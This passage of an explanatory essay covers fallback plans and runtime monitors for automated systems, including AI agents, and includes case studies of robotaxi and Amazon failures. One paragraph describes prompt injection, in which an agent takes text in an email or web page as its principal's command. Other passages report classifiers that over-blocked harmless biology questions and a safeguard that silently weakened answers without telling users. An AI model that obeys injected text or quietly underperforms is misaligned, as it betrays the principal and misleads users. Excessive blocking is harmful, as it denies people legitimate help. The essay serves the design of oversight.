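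The people who approved the plan should have to show that it was reasonable given what they knew, and that they kept it up to date. A dated commitment helps with this too, because it shows how long the plan has gone unchanged.

A regulator can also add a general duty to the specific plan. Under China's standard, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver and must not create unreasonable risks. A car that stopped exactly as its plan required, but in a dangerous place, might still violate that duty. A court does something similar when it reads a missing term into an incomplete contract. But the general duty also brings back some of the argument the plan was supposed to settle about what was reasonable.

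### Blame for the nearest person

A plan can also make the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. This person shields the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took much of the blame, though the design of the control room had misled them.

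Fallback plans often end with a person having to take over, such as the engineer on call or the driver of a Level 3 car. Ji Xuehong, an academic quoted in 经济参考报, reads the Chinese standard as making the company responsible for crashes that the car causes within its operating range, but the driver responsible if they ignore a takeover request for 10 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 333 metres in that time. The standard requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is fit to take over, using at least two signs such as closed eyes or a lowered head. But each assessment may take up to 30 seconds, so a driver could doze off some time before the car detects it.

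A technical standard doesn't settle who pays after a crash. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance under which courts apply the civil code and road traffic law, and can require companies to hand over complete driving data. A bill to revise the traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer answer for traffic violations that occur while the automated system is active. A company that denies the system played any part in the violation would have to prove that. This would make it harder to blame the person in the driver's seat.

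A fallback plan may also rely on too few people. Shavit and colleagues describe a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle the failures. If every copy of the chatbot fails at once, those staff face a hundred times their usual work. They are still responsible under the plan, and the company can blame them for the delay, even though no one could have done the work assigned to them.

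A written plan at least makes such arrangements visible beforehand. An engineer who reads that they must diagnose any database fault within two minutes can object, and after an accident the plan is evidence that the company asked for the impossible. An agent with full discretion might hand over a problem at any moment, before anyone has had a chance to object. A written plan protects the engineer only if the company asks for their view and doesn't punish them for refusing.

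Companies can push responsibility onto each other in the same way. A software firm might ship its agent with a standard fallback plan and have each customer click "approve", which would record a small shop as having approved a plan it had no way to judge. Shavit and colleagues note that responsibility may depend on the setting. If a medical agent makes diagnoses in a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it, but if it is a consumer app, more may fall on the app's maker. By the same reasoning, the shop's click should shift little responsibility to the shop unless it could understand the plan and change it.

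Users may not realise that they need a fallback. In another example from the white paper, an agent scheduling a meeting of five people stops after inviting two. Shavit and colleagues suggest that it prepare a script beforehand to tell those two that the meeting may not happen. They leave open whether a user who approves an action is responsible for ensuring that it has such a fallback. The developer or deployer is usually better placed to do this, because the user sees a request to schedule a meeting and not the steps at which it could fail.

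## How is a locked fallback built and tested?

A fallback plan can fail when the agent needs it, even if people have reviewed and approved it. Control engineers have worked on preventing this since the 1990s, mostly for machines whose main software is too complicated to prove safe. Their best-known design is Simplex. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" sets out the principle behind it. Simplex combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

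Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast sorting program may have bugs, but a short check can show whether the list came out in order. If it didn't, the computer runs bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The user always gets a sorted list, usually quickly.

A steering command is harder to check because whether it was good depends on what happens next. Simplex therefore checks whether the system could still be rescued after carrying out the command.

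### Two controllers and a switch

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes what each part of the architecture has to guarantee. The high-performance controller normally runs the system. It can be complex and can learn, and it doesn't have to guarantee anything. The high-assurance controller has to keep the system stable and safe, even if it performs worse. A decision module watches the system's state and the high-performance controller's proposed actions, and switches to the high-assurance controller if an action looks unsafe. The high-performance controller can't block the switch because it only proposes actions.

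Engineers certify the decision module and the simple controller beforehand. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), this keeps the machine under proper control even if the capable controller has bugs. The simple controller only needs to be able to maintain or recover safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to controllers that use large AI models. For example, a car's simple controller might be able to stop the car but not drive it to the station.

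The guarantee depends on the simple controller and the decision module running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if an operating system fault crashes either of them, the machine is no longer safe. For the overnight server agent, the monitor and the script that makes the database read-only should therefore run on a different machine, under an account the agent can't touch. They also shouldn't depend on the failing database.

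Engineers call this wider family of methods runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that the safety proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can change that controller without repeating the proof. This is a large advantage for AI agents, whose developers may replace the underlying model every few months.

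### When is it too late to switch?

Let $S$ be the set of states that break no safety rule, and let $\phi(t; x)$ be the state the system reaches if the simple controller takes over in state $x$ and runs for time $t$. The simple controller can still keep the system safe from any state in

$$R = \{x : \phi(t; x) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states in $S$ admissible and those in $R$ recoverable. A state can be admissible without being recoverable. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car moving at 100 mph two feet from a wall hasn't hit anything, but it can't avoid the wall. The trigger therefore has to fire before the system breaks any rule.

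Nobody can simulate the simple controller forever, so designers have its manoeuvre end in a safe state. For a car, this is usually a standstill, while a plane can fly in circles and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. If the simulated manoeuvre stays in $S$ and ends in such a state, the starting state is recoverable.

Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², after a delay of 0.5 seconds. To stop, it needs

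$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 \text{ metres}.$$

If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks. If the monitor let the car continue at a gap of 30.5 metres, the gap would be 29 metres at the next check, which is too late. The trigger therefore has to fire at any gap below 31.5 metres. If the capable controller can also accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the threshold rises to about 32.2 metres, because the car might be going faster by the next check. With a slower monitor, such as an AI model that takes a full second to assess each scene, the threshold is 45 metres even if the car holds a constant speed between checks.

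Designers also have to decide when to switch back to the capable controller. As the car slows, it needs less room to stop, so it soon returns to a recoverable state. If the capable controller then takes over and speeds up, the simple controller will have to brake again, and the car will lurch forward. Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the backup stays in control until a set release condition, such as a complete stop. A latched fallback avoids the lurching but keeps the capable controller out for longer.

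### How certain does the monitor have to be?

The braking calculation depends on an accurate estimate of how hard the car can brake. On a wet road, the car might decelerate at only 3 m/s² and would need 45 metres to stop. If it started braking 31.5 metres from the obstacle, it would hit it at 9 m/s.

The monitor may have to act without knowing whether the road is wet. Let $p$ be the probability of danger, $F$ the cost of a needless switch and $M$ the cost of a missed one, each compared with making the right choice. Switching has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and carrying on has an expected cost of $pM$. Switching is better when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

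$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

Suppose the gap is 46 metres. The car can safely wait if the road is dry, but if it is wet, this is the last check at which braking will still work. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, so the car should brake unless it is at least 99.9% sure that the road is dry.

In the earlier example of the server alarm, a needless shutdown costs $F = 10$ and a missed attack costs $M = 90$ more than shutting down would have, so the threshold is $10/100 = 0.1$. Just above the threshold, nearly nine alarms in ten are harmless, but shutting down is still the better choice. If a missed attack costs 1,000 in total, then $M = 990$, the threshold falls to 0.01, and stopping one attack is worth up to 99 needless shutdowns. A high share of needless switches therefore doesn't by itself show that the trigger is badly set.

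A rarer danger requires stronger evidence. If only one alarm in 1,000 comes from an attack, then with a threshold of 0.1 the server should shut down only if the monitor's reading is at least 111 times as likely during an attack as with a full disk. The monitor's estimate of $p$ is also hard to trust in a situation unlike any it was tested on. Designers can have unfamiliar readings trigger the fallback on their own, though that will add needless switches.

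### A fallback that changes ten times a second

A fixed fallback can make a system overcautious. If a car's only fallback is to brake in its lane, it must slow to about 13.5 m/s whenever the gap ahead is 25 metres. It could safely drive faster when the shoulder is empty, because it could steer there in an emergency, but nobody can list in advance every place where the shoulder will be empty.

Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff developed a middle course for self-driving cars, in which the car always has a verified fallback but keeps calculating new ones. In each cycle:

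1. The car's main planner proposes the next short stretch of driving.
2. The safety software works out everywhere that other road users could be, assuming they obey the traffic rules.
3. It looks for a manoeuvre that starts at the end of the proposed stretch, avoids all those places and brings the car to a safe stop.
4. If it finds one, the car drives the stretch and stores the manoeuvre as its new fallback. Otherwise, the car carries out the fallback it stored in the previous cycle.

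If the car starts with a safe fallback, it will always have one, because it keeps each fallback until it has verified the next. The rule that the car must have a verified way to stop is locked, but the plan itself can be anything that passes the check. If a van is parked on the shoulder, the next fallback won't use the shoulder.

The backup planner doesn't have to be simple either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, although the networks sometimes give unsafe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses the term "proofs-on-demand" for designs that move certification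 to runtime.

Recomputing helps in new situations because the plan can use whatever the car sees around it. Hobbs and colleagues add that working out $R$ beforehand is often impractical for a complex system, and tends to give a set that is much too small. But predictions become less accurate further into the future. Recomputing also relies on assumptions fixed in advance, so the car may have no safe manoeuvre ready for a driver who jumps a red light.

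Nobody can approve ten manoeuvres a second, so reviewers have to approve the check and its assumptions instead. The car can still record each stored plan, which lets investigators compare what it did with what it had committed to a moment earlier. But a fixed plan is more useful to a passenger or traffic controller who needs to know in advance where the car will stop.

### Software that can't just stop

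Simplex suits cars because a stopped car is usually safe, but stopping software halfway can do harm. For example, many operating systems keep recent changes in memory before writing them to disk, so cutting the power can leave files in an inconsistent state.

Suppose the server agent is moving the shop's customer records to a new database. It copies the records, switches the shop over to the new database and then deletes the old one. If it freezes during the switch, some orders may go to the old database and others to the new one. The right fallback depends on how far the agent has got:

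| Last completed step | Fallback |
| --- | --- |
| Copied the records | Delete the copy |
| Switched the shop over | Switch back, then copy across any orders placed since |
| Deleted the old database | Finish the move and repair any faults in the new database |

Deleting the copy is a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state. Databases can do this automatically for a group of changes, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Copying the later orders across is a compensating action, a new step that makes up for something the system can't undo. A refund compensates for a mistaken charge, for example, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. If the agent has emailed the wrong people, it can only send a correction.

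The idea of a recoverable state carries over fairly well. The agent should take a step only if some tested sequence of actions would lead from the result to a safe state. An agent that deletes the shop's only backup breaks this rule even if the shop is running perfectly, much like the car that can no longer avoid the wall but hasn't hit it yet. The agent should test the new database before it deletes the old one, because it can't switch back afterward.

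Designers can make more states recoverable by making steps easier to reverse. The agent could move unwanted files to a holding folder for a week instead of deleting them, or hold payments for an hour before sending them. The delay gives the monitor and the engineers time to notice a mistake.

An agent built on a language model can mistake text in a web page or an email for a command from its principal, a risk that physical machines seldom face. One protection is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, an agent that pays invoices might commit to reading the amount, paying it to the supplier account listed in the company's own records if it is below £500, and asking a person otherwise. An invoice can then change the amount, but it can't change who gets the money or add another step.

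Like most locks, this protection also blocks legitimate changes. If the supplier really has changed banks, the agent can't act on an invoice with the new bank details. The lock also wouldn't stop an invoice for £499 that should have been for £49, so the principal has to check the values as well as the steps.

### Handing over to a weaker model

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had ever made generally available, with a fallback built in. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice.

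This resembles Simplex, except that nobody has proved Opus 4.8 safe. It serves as the fallback because it can do less harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that the classifiers fired so consistently in cybersecurity tests that the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Users also lose less from a needless switch with this fallback. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. By the formula above, a lower $F$ justifies a more sensitive trigger.

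Anthropic made the trigger very sensitive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately catch many requests that are probably harmless, and that this safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology, the company blocked almost everything at first because misuse could be catastrophic, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. In the formula, $M$ was so large that even a tiny probability of harm justified a switch.

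At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes justified switches, so needless ones affected a smaller share of sessions. But the needless switches were concentrated among certain users. An anonymous test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked none of the 45 in maths, philosophy and econometrics. This was a small test of one configuration, but the results fit Anthropic's account of what it was blocking.

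In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. With Fable 5.1 in September, cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool fell by about 60%. *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this drop to a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the figure overstates how much better the classifiers became at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

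The same announcement allows a fairly clean estimate of how much the switches lower performance, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an outside test of AI agents in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, against 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8, but the diverted tasks may have been harder. Needless switches can also drive customers away. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

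A second check can reduce needless switches without missing many dangerous requests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Claude Opus 5 screens for cybersecurity risks. A quick probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model checks only the requests the probe flags. Suppose the probe flags 99% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones. Of those flagged requests, the second model catches 99% of the dangerous ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch about 98% of all dangerous requests and stop only 0.5% of harmless ones.

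One of Fable 5's original safeguards was hidden. On requests about developing frontier language models, the system would limit Claude's effectiveness without telling the user or switching to another model, according to Anthropic's description, quoted in Willison (2026). After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. A user who doesn't know that a fallback is running can't report a needless one and may rely on a worse answer.

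### Who can override, and how quickly?

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The plane dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another plane, radioed "two recover" three times. At the third call, the F-16's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to introduce runtime assurance. In an emergency this fast, a fallback that waits for approval is useless. People can only decide beforehand how it will work, or take over once it has made the system safe.

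When there is more time, a quick override reduces the loss from a false alarm, so the trigger can be more sensitive. Suppose a needless server shutdown loses 10 because the shop stays closed for eight hours. If an engineer can confirm within an hour that the disk is merely full, the loss falls to 1.25, and the threshold drops from 0.1 to $1.25/91.25$, or about 0.014. The company should decide how fast its engineers will respond before it sets the trigger.

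It makes sense to let more people start a fallback than suspend it, since switching needlessly usually does less harm than failing to switch when necessary. The agent itself might be allowed to start the plan but never to end it. An override should cover a single incident, leave a record and expire automatically, because engineers who turn off an alarm at 3 a.m. may forget to turn it back on. Requiring a second engineer to agree would make each override harder to invoke, as with the escape clauses that economists study, but would also slow it down.

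Fable 5's users can choose what happens after the classifiers block a request, but they can't override the block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays with Opus after a switch, but the user can go back to Fable at any time. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the fallback again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The user may not have caused the block, because the classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads.

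Anthropic grants broader exceptions in advance. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic can then decide in an unhurried review instead of when someone wants an answer, but this doesn't help a schoolteacher with an occasional biology question.

### Rehearsal

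Most fallbacks run so rarely that faults in them can go unnoticed for years. Amazon found this out in 2001, when a fallback turned a partial failure into a much larger outage. The server company should therefore practise its plan with the database actually failing on a test copy. In a drill, it might discover that the paging system depends on the same database, or that the engineer on call no longer has the password. The company can test the trigger separately by replaying past incidents and ordinary nights, and counting how often the trigger misses a danger or fires for no reason.

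Drills can establish only modest reliability. If a plan fails with probability $q$, it will pass $n$ independent drills in a row with probability $(1-q)^n$. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, the company needs 299 drills without a failure. The company can run that many automated drills overnight, but not that many drills that involve waking an engineer.

Testing alone cannot show that the most dangerous systems are safe enough. Hobbs and colleagues cite the standard in commercial aviation, where "extremely improbable" means about one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of flying without a failure. This is the main reason Simplex uses a controller simple enough to analyse mathematically. But the analysis is of a model of the machine, and the guarantee fails if the real machine behaves too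 differently from the model. Engineers therefore still need to test whether the brakes deliver 5 m/s².

### Expiry dates

A tested plan can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. If the car's brakes wear until they deliver only 4.5 m/s², it needs 32.5 metres to stop, and the 31.5-metre trigger fires too late. If the shop's sales double, an overnight shutdown will lose the shop twice as much as its owners assumed when they approved it.

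An expiry date forces someone to review the plan. It should come sooner where the facts change quickly, and some events, such as a new database or a change to what the agent is allowed to do, should end the approval immediately. Fable's fallback changed a good deal in its first three months. Anthropic retrained the cybersecurity classifier by the end of June, narrowed the biology trigger in August, and also replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. None of these changes gave Fable control over what happened to a flagged request.

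The principal also has to decide what happens if nobody renews the plan in time. The safer choice is to keep the old plan in force for emergencies and withdraw the agent's permission for risky work, such as moving the database, until someone has tested the plan again. Letting the lock lapse would give the agent full discretion just because someone missed a deadline.

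## How have scripted fallbacks failed in situations nobody planned for?

In four incidents between 2001 and 2026, software appears to have carried out a fallback as designed and caused harm by doing so. Three involved driverless taxis and one involved Amazon's website. Each fallback relied on an assumption that was true on ordinary days.

| Incident | Trigger | Fallback | Assumption that failed |
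| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, 2023 | The car detects a side impact | Pull over | The car knows where the person it hit is |
| Apollo Go, 2026 | Probably a lost link to the company's servers | Stop on the spot | A stopped car is safe |
| Waymo, 2025 | The car is unsure at a dark traffic light | Wait for a person to confirm | Someone will answer quickly |
| Amazon, about 2001 | A web server's cache fails | Query the database directly | Only a few caches fail at once |

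Cruise's software misidentified the event that triggered its fallback. Apollo Go's cars stopped, which was supposed to be safe, in places where stopping was dangerous, and stopping at the same time made the danger worse. At Waymo and Amazon, a response that worked for one machine failed when hundreds needed it at once.

### Cruise: a misread trigger

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

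The car moved because it was carrying out a fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either pulled a car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on what the car had hit, which side was hit and how severe the collision seemed.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and filed the firm's analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The software located an impact based on where it had last tracked the object. Just before the collision, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This made the car move to the outermost lane and stop there, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

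The car was already in the outermost lane and would have counted as having arrived if its map hadn't mislabelled the edge of the lane. Two errors together moved the car, and either one alone probably wouldn't have. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

The software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person, so it didn't matter that it had stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian. But the designers had no equally cautious rule for uncertainty about where she was.

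A cruder fallback ended the dragging. The woman's body held back one of the rear wheels, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a "degraded state", which made it stop. Exponent calls this an immediate stop, but it took three seconds, and hard braking from 7.7 mph, the car's top speed during the dragging, would have taken less than one. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that this mode slows the car gradually. Without this fallback, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The wheel trigger worked in a situation nobody had imagined because it only checked whether the car was moving normally, while the collision trigger depended on the car correctly identifying what had happened in the accident.

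More discretion might not have helped. A planner free to choose any response, but given the same wrong information about a side impact, might well have pulled over too, since leaving the traffic lane is usually sensible after a minor bump. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating, but that driver would have had more information than the car did.

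Koopman recommends giving the car less freedom by making it wait briefly for remote staff after a crash before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what was happening, but the car was already pulling over. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move because robotaxis that blocked traffic had attracted intense criticism.

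A needless wait blocks a lane for a few minutes. If driving off with someone under the car is 10,000 times as bad, the earlier formula for setting triggers implies that the car should stay put unless it is at least 99.99% sure nobody is there. This car's evidence was far too weak for that, because it had just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. It then recalled the collision software on 950 vehicles. Cruise says the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

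Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving a million miles a month would have one such collision every ten months to eight years, so ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed the problem. Simulation could have, if someone had thought of the situation. After the accident, Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' sense of which scenarios are reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering.

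### Wuhan: a safe state in the wrong place

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that some had stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

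Police said that nobody was injured and that passengers got out safely. But a July article on the Chinese news site ifeng reported several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police arrived. A later ifeng report describes a passenger who pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time. That passenger reached customer service only after more than 20 phone calls, and the rescue staff still didn't come. Others had less trouble, including one who got through in about ten seconds, heard that there was a network fault and walked away.

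Nobody appears to have published an official finding on the cause. The police preliminarily blamed a "system failure". On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it would publish its conclusions, but FintecDaily reported that as of 5 September Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor the repair. The July article on ifeng says, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were. This fits what the passenger heard about a network fault, but it doesn't explain why only about a tenth of the fleet seems to have stopped.

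If the explanation is right, the trigger worked and the cars did what their designers intended. But stopping on an elevated ring road at night leaves passengers with nowhere safe to go, and drivers behind may not expect a stationary car. Stopping on a quiet side street might have been fine, and the loose definition of a minimal risk condition covers both cases.

A longer script could have handled this by having a car on an elevated road continue to the next exit before stopping, and a car on a side street stop at the kerb. A lost data link is foreseeable, so the designers could have written and tested both instructions in advance.

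Letting the cars choose where to stop, as Waymo's cars can when they lose their link, might also have helped if only the link failed. But if the driving software itself was at fault, a car that kept going could have been more dangerous than one that stopped. Without a published cause, it is impossible to say which plan would have been better that night.

The stop was much more harmful because so many cars stopped at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 cars loses its link and stops for ten minutes once a month. If the failures are independent, on average only 0.23 cars are stopped at any moment, and one recovery crew can probably cope. If all the cars depend on one server that fails for ten minutes a month, each car stops just as often, but all 1,000 stop together. A safety record that counts stops per car would be the same in both cases.

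Apollo Go stopped taking passengers in Wuhan the next day. China also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. It had lifted the suspension by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). The Wuhan service returned in August in three districts, mainly on simpler roads outside the centre. The June draft of the national standard GB 44721-2026 would require cars to handle a lost connection by themselves.

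Apollo Go also changed its user terms on 18 August. FintecDaily reports that the terms now list network failures and lost communications as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. This may affect who bears the loss after another stoppage, but it doesn't change where the cars stop.

### Waymo: a check that didn't scale

A power cut on 20 December 2025 darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

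Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that some lights were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed the usual number, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

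A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Suppose also that during a blackout, each moving car needs an answer every 20 minutes on average and stands still until it gets one.

With 200 cars, about ten requests arrive each minute and the workers keep up easily. With 800 cars, 40 arrive each minute at first, so the queue grows. It stops growing when 400 cars are standing still, because the other 400 then send 20 requests a minute, the most the workers can answer. In general, with $N$ cars that each drive for $T$ minutes between requests, and workers who can answer $m$ requests a minute, the number of stopped cars settles near $N - mT$ whenever that is well above zero. Here $mT = 400$.

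| Cars in the area | Cars stopped at any moment | Time to get an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | About 5 | 30 seconds |
| 800 | About 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1,600 | About 1,200 | 60 minutes |

A test with one car, or even 200, would reveal no problem. Doubling the fleet from 800 to 1,600 without hiring anyone triples the number of stopped cars. But if each car needed an answer only every 50 minutes, 800 cars would send 16 requests a minute and the long queue would disappear.

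Real delays could be worse than in this example because stopped cars can block each other. Smith saw images of this happening with Waymo's cars, and suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each request separately. Smith also suspects that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests, which are a problem across the industry, can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

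*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the harm. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday, and thinks staff recorded too few because they had more urgent work.

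The backlog also made it harder to report stuck cars and get them cleared away. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on this hotline, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

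Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's later account points to the number of requests instead. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The outage was also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California often loses power.

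In this case more discretion probably would have helped. Over 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which suggests most of the cars could handle the road ahead. The figure doesn't prove the checks were unnecessary, though, because some of those cars presumably moved only after a person had said yes. The number of times staff said no would be more useful, but Waymo's answer to the regulator doesn't include it. Police officers were also directing traffic at some junctions, where a car that took its turn could have made a mistake.

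Waymo's repairs do give the cars more freedom. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can take the outage into account and request help less often. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which lets staff step in sooner. A fixed time limit could have helped too. For example, a car that had waited two minutes for an answer could have pulled over if it was safe.

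Waiting for a person was the problem here, but it would probably have prevented the dragging in the Cruise accident. Waiting makes more sense after a collision because a mistake can be fatal, and collisions are rare and usually happen one at a time, so a few remote workers can deal with them. Dark traffic lights affect hundreds of cars at once, and the cars usually handle them well. A rule that every car must wait for a person after a collision could still fail in an earthquake, when many cars might hit something within the same minute.

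### Amazon: the fallback that took down the warehouses

Around 2001, Amazon began showing shipping speeds next to the products on its website. The information was in a database that its warehouses also used, and the database couldn't handle so many requests. So engineers gave each web server a cache, a separate program that kept copies of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

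This fallback worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database, which locked up. The whole website went down because the servers were waiting for replies. Warehouses worldwide also needed the database, and they stopped until engineers fixed the problem. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

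Suppose, again with invented figures, that the caches normally answer 98% of requests and the database answers the other 2%. If one server in a hundred loses its cache, the load on the database rises by about half, which it might handle. If every server loses its cache, the load rises to 50 times its normal level. An engineer who tested the fallback by switching off one cache would have seen it work.

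Replacing the script with an AI agent on each server might not have changed much. Each agent would see that its own cache had failed and that the database was still responding, so querying the database would look reasonable. If the agents were copies of one model, they would probably all reach this conclusion within seconds of each other. To avoid overloading the database, the agents would need to know what the other servers were doing, or the database would need to limit the queries it accepts. A simpler script that left the shipping speeds off the page would have avoided the problem without requiring any judgement.

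### Should anyone build fallbacks?

Gabrielson, the AWS engineer, bases much of the case against fallbacks on this outage. Another example is a program that requests memory and tries a second method if the request fails. A tester can simulate the failed request, but real requests usually fail because the computer has almost run out of memory, and the test doesn't recreate the problems that shortage causes for everything else on the machine.

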